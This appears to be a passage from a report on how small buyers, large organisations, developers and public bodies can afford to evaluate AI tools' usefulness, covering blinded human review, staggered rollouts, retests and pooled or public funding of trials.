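A small buyer should begin with studies others have paid for. Schools, for example, can consult Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which grew from 20 causal studies in March to 52 in November, though it warns against assuming the findings hold in every school. The buyer can then use public benchmarks to choose two or three systems and have staff judge 100 pieces of work from the best candidate without knowing who wrote them. At ten minutes each, that takes about 17 hours and gives a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points. Reading 20 more pieces a month adds 40 hours over a year. This would reveal a collapse in quality but not a five-point fall, so the buyer should also insist on a contract it can cancel at short notice.

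For a large organisation, the best first step is usually a staggered rollout in random order, followed by regular retests. Quarterly retests of 1,090 cases each would cost an estimated $109,000 to $327,000 in reviewers' time over three years. The company in the example can afford that, but it would be a waste for a company whose tool saves $50,000 a year. A separate trial before adoption makes sense if a failure could do lasting harm or if the tool probably won't work.

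Developers and public bodies make decisions that affect many users, so they can justify studies that no single buyer would fund. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which deals with dangerous uses, advises developers to combine benchmarks with human studies of the most important scenarios, preferably in partnership with government AI safety institutes. The same combination would work for usefulness. A developer could run cheap tests on every version and, twice a year, a large trial on the uses that matter most. It should also keep the tested versions available to outside researchers.

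Righetti suggests that AI companies could pay for trials through a common fund, or that AI safety institutes could run them. Paskov and colleagues see a role for governments and charities where no single organisation has a reason to pay, and their interviewees expected large savings from sharing tasks. The biology trial had support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it. This limit matters when industry pays, because the funders may also be selling the models being tested.

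Buyers could also pool their money. Twenty firms sharing a $1.9 million study would pay $95,000 each, and each would then only need to run a small check on whether the result holds for its own staff and work.
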